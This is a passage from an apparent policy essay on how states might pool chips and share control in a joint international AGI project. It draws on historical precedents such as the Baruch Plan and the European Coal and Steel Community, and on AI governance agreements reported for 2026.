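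The American policy probably mattered most after Europa failed. European governments could have given up on rockets and bought American launches. They were also negotiating a part in NASA's programme after the Moon landings, talks the historian Sebesta calls "painful and controversial". In 1973 they agreed to build Spacelab, a laboratory for the American space shuttle, but still paid for Ariane. If the United States had promised to launch any European satellite, including commercial rivals to Intelsat, Ariane would have been harder to justify, though it might have gone ahead anyway.

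In this case one country refused to share a capability, and Europe had never handed its own rockets over to Intelsat. Members of a pooled AGI project would give up their own capability in exchange for access to a common one. But if the project reserved the right to deny a member access to the shared models, or to stop it from using them commercially, that member would have a reason like France's to build an alternative. A firm guarantee of access would make rebuilding harder to justify at home, even for a member that could eventually manage it.

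## Whether sovereign states would hand over the means

A government that hands over its chips before its partners do has to rely on their good faith. In the earlier bargaining example, the leader expected 80 of the 100 that the coalition would produce, but got only 55 when the states renegotiated after it had given up most of its solo option. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side makes a concession it can't undo and the other then uses its stronger position to demand better terms. A leader that expects this will fail the entry condition and stay out, even if everyone would gain from the project. Partners who want it to join can change the order in which states hand things over, guarantee its share, or put up collateral that they would lose by breaking their promise.

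### Handing over in stages

Suppose two equally strong states each pledge ten blocks of chips. A state that hands over all ten first loses them all if its partner backs out. If they take turns handing over one block at a time, neither can be more than one block worse off than the other. Smaller blocks reduce the risk further but slow the transfer.

Contributing in turns protects a state from a partner that takes the chips and leaves, but the partners can still renegotiate along the way. The leader's share would stay constant only if each stage added as much to the project's value as it removed from the value of the leader's solo option, or if the follower gave up as much as the leader did.

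States with unequal amounts of compute will also disagree about how much each should hand over at each stage. Suppose the leader has 75 units and the other members have 25 between them. If everyone hands over a tenth of their original compute at each stage, then at the halfway point the leader will still have 37.5 units outside the project and the others 12.5. If the plan collapsed then, the leader would have the same three-to-one advantage it started with. The others might want the leader to come down to their total of 25 first, but then it would have to give up 50 units before they gave up any.

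The stages would also have to be quick. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will make up about 6% of it in three years. A three-year schedule for handing over today's chips would therefore transfer very little, so it would have to specify a share of whatever each member owned at each stage.

States could avoid having to decide who goes first by acting simultaneously. That is hard to do when shipping chips, but it might work with locks built into the chips. Aarne and Petrie's design would require chips that nobody makes yet, which would accept new rules only once every major state had signed the rules, so all the restrictions could take effect together.

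### Guaranteed votes and deposits

The partners could instead protect a state's share through voting rules. Under Forethought's draft treaty, amendments need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any attempt to reduce its 52% share. Smaller founders would be less secure. Even under the stricter rule, which also requires six of the nine founders to agree, the United States and five others could vote to cut the shares of the remaining three. Small founders would be wise to insist that nobody can reduce a member's share without its consent.

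A written guarantee is only useful if the partners keep it. They could make it more credible by depositing money or other assets with a neutral party. In the example, the follower gains 25 from the new bargaining, so it would need to deposit something it values at more than 25. Chip-producing countries could deliver several years' supply in advance as another kind of deposit.

Deposits are better suited to handling disputes over shares than to preventing a seizure of the project. If the first state to control AGI could dominate all the others, no government would own anything valuable enough that the threat of losing it would deter a seizure. The neutral party holding the deposits would also have to decide who had broken the agreement, possibly against the wishes of a much stronger state.

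### Unions that are hard to leave

Some states want a union because it is hard to leave. Rector (2009), in *Federations*, argues that states give up their independence, even when an alliance or a customs union would bring most of the same benefits, because cooperation can leave some of them vulnerable. If a state reorganises its economy or defence around its partners, they may later demand more in return for continuing to cooperate. Such a state will hold out for a federal constitution, whose common institutions make it harder for every member to leave. Rector calls this "contrived symmetry" and tests the argument on cases including the federation of the Australian colonies, which New Zealand decided not to join.

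An ally of the United States that closed its national AI programme and relied on data centres in America would be in this position, and would have good reason to ask the Americans to put some of their own chips out of reach too. Rector's theory suggests that weaker members might be the ones to demand pooling. To get the leader to agree, they would need to offer something it wanted badly enough, such as chips or chipmaking machines.

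A weak state may refuse to join a union that it can't leave. *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* (Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner, 2025) models two states that produce more together than apart. In each period, one state controls the common budget and offers the other a share. If the other refuses, a costly deadlock follows.

Suppose again that the leader would make 70 alone, the follower 10, and the two together 100. A deadlock costs each state 5, and the leader is in control nine years out of ten. If neither can leave, the leader needs to offer the follower only 5 a year, what it would get in a deadlock. In the tenth year the follower is in control and keeps 35. On average it gets 8 a year, less than the 10 it could make alone, so it won't join.

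If either state can leave without penalty, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, the leader has to offer the follower about 7.5 a year to keep it in. The follower's average rises to just over 10, which is enough for it to join. The leader gets almost 90, compared with 70 without a union.

Pooling would weaken this protection, because a right to leave is worth little to a follower with no better alternative. Weak members would want leaving to be hard for the leader and easy for themselves, while the leader would want the opposite. International law doesn't settle whose preference should prevail. Huysmans (2018) notes that withdrawal clauses are fairly common in treaties but rare in federations, though the European Union lets members leave after two years' notice.

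### The plan for an atomic monopoly

In 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, then the most valuable military technology in the world. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, published the original plan in March. A board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal wrote it, and most of the ideas came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb.

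*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes an Atomic Development Authority, connected to the United Nations, with a monopoly on all "intrinsically dangerous" work. The authority would control uranium and thorium, run the plants that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep other research and safer reactors, under licence. The report rejects both a simple ban on atomic weapons and a ban that relied on inspectors. According to the report, national competition in atomic energy was itself a major cause of danger, partly because rich uranium deposits existed in so few places.

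The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to maintain a "strategic balance". A government could still seize the plants on its soil, but this would warn the others, who could then seize the ones on theirs. Spreading a joint AGI project's data centres evenly among its members would create a similar balance. But a country would have needed time to turn a seized atomic plant into a stock of bombs, while a host that seized a finished AGI and the chips to run it could start using it immediately.

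A state gives up less by sharing a lead it expects to lose soon. Sharing would eventually have ended the United States' lead in atomic weapons, but the consultants accepted this because they expected the lead to disappear anyway. They noted that most estimates of how long it would last ranged from five to twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen wartime research, expected three or four years at most. They were nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

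The consultants thought the authority should take control of uranium first, but they left the rest of the timetable to negotiation. Governments would have to decide when the United States should transfer its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, its bombs, and the laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants thought the order of these transfers would not affect whether the system worked, but might determine whether countries accepted it. American scientists would also share their knowledge in stages, beginning with theory and leaving weapons research until late. The consultants could not tell how much time the early disclosures would save a rival, but guessed that it might be a year or so, or none.

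The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also reassured Americans that the atomic plants would stay on US soil throughout the transition, so the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down. Soviet leaders could read this too, and see that a breakdown would leave them at a disadvantage.

### Baruch's conditions and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for countries that broke the rules and insisted that none of the Security Council's five permanent members be able to veto them. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that the United States would give up its superiority step by step if the others accepted these terms. But it would stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones only when an adequate system of control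 was working, according to the text of the proposal in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's foreign minister. Baruch also made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, so Congress might still have refused.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament before inspection. Smith (1946), a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, summarises Gromyko's proposal as a treaty to ban making and using atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its uranium deposits to an international authority and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

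Taking turns would have been difficult because the two sides had different things to give up. The Soviet Union had no bombs to exchange for American ones. It could offer access to its territory and an end to its secret programme, but neither was easy to divide into equal steps.

On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The proposal then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the two sides never agreed.

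A better timetable might not have saved the plan. University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet leadership had already made the bomb a top priority. It is just as uncertain whether the United States would have been willing to go through with the plan. In July 1946, during the talks, Congress passed the law that cut off even British scientists, so it is hard to imagine it handing Los Alamos to an international body soon afterwards.

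### Coal and steel

Four years later, European governments did agree to put important industries under a common authority. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed to combine the management of French and West German coal and steel to make war between the two countries "materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them in the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952.

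West Germany had poor prospects on its own when it joined the European Coal and Steel Community. The wartime Allies still limited its steel production, and an international authority decided how much of the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel it had to export. The Community promised to replace these controls with rules that would also bind France. France got more secure access to the German coke its steelworks needed, and a say over German industry that it would probably have lost as West Germany recovered. Britain, the largest coal and steel producer in western Europe, did not join.

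The European Coal and Steel Community took very little physical capacity from its members. Its executive, the High Authority, could tax production, fine companies, act against cartels and forbid subsidies. Companies had to report major investments to the High Authority, but it could block them only in limited cases. The treaty left the ownership of mines and steelworks unchanged, and they stayed where they were, with the same workers. When Europe had too much coal in 1959, the governments refused the High Authority's request for emergency powers to restrict production.

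A country that left in 1960 would therefore have kept every mine and furnace. It would have lost some markets and suppliers, and broken a 50-year treaty that had no withdrawal clause. The Community pursued the aim in Schuman's phrase mainly through trade and supervision. The IOCCR plan models its executive on the High Authority, but it would also move the chips, which has no precedent in the Community.

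### The European army

The same six governments also tried to pool their armed forces, which were closer to national survival. In October 1950 the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army, so that West Germany could rearm without having an army of its own. The six signed a treaty in May 1952 to create the European Defence Community, which would have combined national units into mixed corps with a common command and budget. Members could have kept separate forces only for certain purposes, such as defending overseas territories, and would have needed the Community's permission to make war materials, including atomic weapons.

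This time France had the most to lose, because it would have had to give up control of most of its army, while West Germany had no army. West Germany and the three smallest countries ratified the treaty. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to drop it without a full debate.

French deputies had several reasons for rejecting the treaty. Some objected to losing control of the army, others to any German soldiers at all, and many worried about being left alone with West Germany, since Britain would not join. The treaty also seemed less urgent after Stalin's death and the end of the Korean War in 1953. So the vote doesn't prove that the plan failed because of pooling alone. But the arrangement that replaced it involved much less pooling. France kept its own army, West Germany joined NATO in 1955 with its own army and a promise not to make atomic, biological or chemical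 weapons, and Britain promised to keep troops on the continent.

European governments accepted supervision of coal and steel industries that they kept, but in 1954 France refused to merge the forces it relied on for defence. West Germany accepted both plans because it had the least to give up and the most to gain from being treated as an equal. Most countries today are in West Germany's position on AGI, while the United States is in France's, but with a much larger lead.

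### What the leader would gain

The inducements Forethought lists for the United States include sharing costs, securing its chip supply and recruiting foreign researchers. Forethought also suggests that some of the best American researchers might be more willing to work for an international project than for a national one, and to accept strict security there. Other countries' votes would also make it harder for any one person or group to take control of AGI.

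Sharing costs could save a lot of money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the holders of paid shares split that in proportion to their holdings, the United States would pay about $580 billion if the project had sold all the shares on offer, and about $780 billion if it had sold only the founders' shares. But American companies pay for frontier training today, so the US government would take on a huge bill while those companies saved the money.

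Besides withholding chips and researchers, allies could threaten to sell to China instead or close their markets to American AI. They could also buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project. Some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war. Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe another country is about to gain overwhelming power.

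It adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because its plan asks little of the United States, which would still make most decisions. That argument applies to the votes, but less well to the parts of the plan that would stop the United States from leaving with the project. Off switches under foreign control and a divided model would be much bigger concessions than a few lost votes. A plan without such concessions would need only mild threats, but it would do little to keep the leading country from leaving.

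American leaders' beliefs about AI could also make a joint project more or less likely. If they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, sharing costs would be one of the project's main attractions. If they expect an intelligence explosion, Forethought thinks they would accept larger sacrifices to gain its benefits safely. That makes a joint project more likely, though Forethought considers this case the less likely of the two. But expecting an intelligence explosion would also make winning alone more attractive. It would favour a joint project only if American leaders also feared losing control of AI or what other countries would do to stop them.

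### China's position

China would have a strong reason to want a joint project, since it has perhaps a sixth as much AI compute as the United States and can't freely buy the best chips. A fair agreement would give it access to better systems and end a race in which it is behind. But the terms might not seem fair to China. Forethought would invite it to join only after the nine founders, on the assumption that the United States would not accept China as a founder.

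China would have little influence over the project. If it bought every share on offer, it would hold 23% of the votes, plus just under 1% from the shares reserved for countries in good standing. With about 24%, it could not block even a major decision, because blocking one takes a third of the votes. It would also have to stop unapproved frontier training at home while all the project's data centres were in the founders' territory, half of them in the United States. The Soviet Union raised much the same objection in 1946.

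A direct deal between the United States and China could avoid one of the problems of that negotiation, because both have chips to hand over. They could take turns. If each reduced in proportion to its holdings, the United States would give up at least six chips' worth of compute for every one from China. China would probably object that this preserved the American lead, and the United States would have to trust China's figures. The two countries don't seem close to such talks, and a July briefing from Brookings was titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

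### Suppliers and states with little compute

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would give up much of their leverage by joining. They could keep some of it by committing supplies one year at a time, in return for votes and access to the models. But withholding supplies would cost their companies sales, and Japan and South Korea would also risk their relations with the United States, which protects them.

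Taiwan would have more reason to worry, because the project would depend on its factories without making it a founder. Taiwan could apply to join later, but it would have less influence over the terms. It might also fear that new factories elsewhere would make other countries less interested in defending it.

Countries with little compute would lose little by giving up the option to build AGI alone. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* puts Europe's share of global AI compute at 5%. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together such countries can preserve some independence. A joint project would give them access to systems they could not build themselves. Their main concern would be whether the stronger members kept their promises.

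Some of these countries want a pool that would give them more compute of their own. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Like the European Future AI Initiative, these pools would strengthen members instead of making them dependent.

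### What governments have agreed to so far

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a statement in which the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries called for tighter control of frontier AI. They wanted companies to test models before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passed certain capability thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed that day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

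The statement shows some support for the inspections that an exclusive project would need, but it doesn't mention developing AI jointly or handing over chips. The signatories also have few of the chips. A list published a day earlier in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes only four of Forethought's nine proposed founders: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands.

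A state's failure to sign an agreement is weak evidence that it opposes the agreement's aims. France hosted its own initiative in November, the Paris Call, whose first signatories were six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to common methods for evaluating models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, though a French safety group complained that the agreement lacked strong enforcement. A company that can shut down its own model gives up far less control than a government that lets foreign leaders shut down its models.

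Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: humans can intervene when AI goes wrong, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and the public benefits. Britain is also offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute. That is a small step towards sharing talent, but under the proposal every country would keep its own chips and companies. The proposal would also need the United States and China, as *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) points out.

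Governments have gone further on supply chains. In the Pax Silica declaration, first signed in December 2025, the United States and partners including Japan and South Korea promised to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips and other inputs to AI. The United States announced an expansion in June 2026 (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). The declaration suggests that chip-producing countries will coordinate with Washington, but they have not asked for a share of control over American AI in return. If the United States can secure its chip supply this way, it has one less reason to join a project that would limit its freedom.

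That same month, the US government showed how easily it could cut off foreign users. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The directive aimed to stop foreign nationals from using the models. In *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), the European AI Forum called the directive a reminder that Europe needed its own technology, and demanded a summit on AI sovereignty.

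The order shows that Washington has the legal power to direct its AI companies, which it would need to commit them to a joint project, but it is little evidence of whether the United States would accept one on good terms. It also gives allies a reason to doubt American promises of access. A government that closed its national programme in exchange for access to a model running in the United States could be left with neither if Washington issued another such order. Allies could reduce this risk by asking for a working copy of the model in data centres outside the United States, beyond the reach of American export controls as far as possible.
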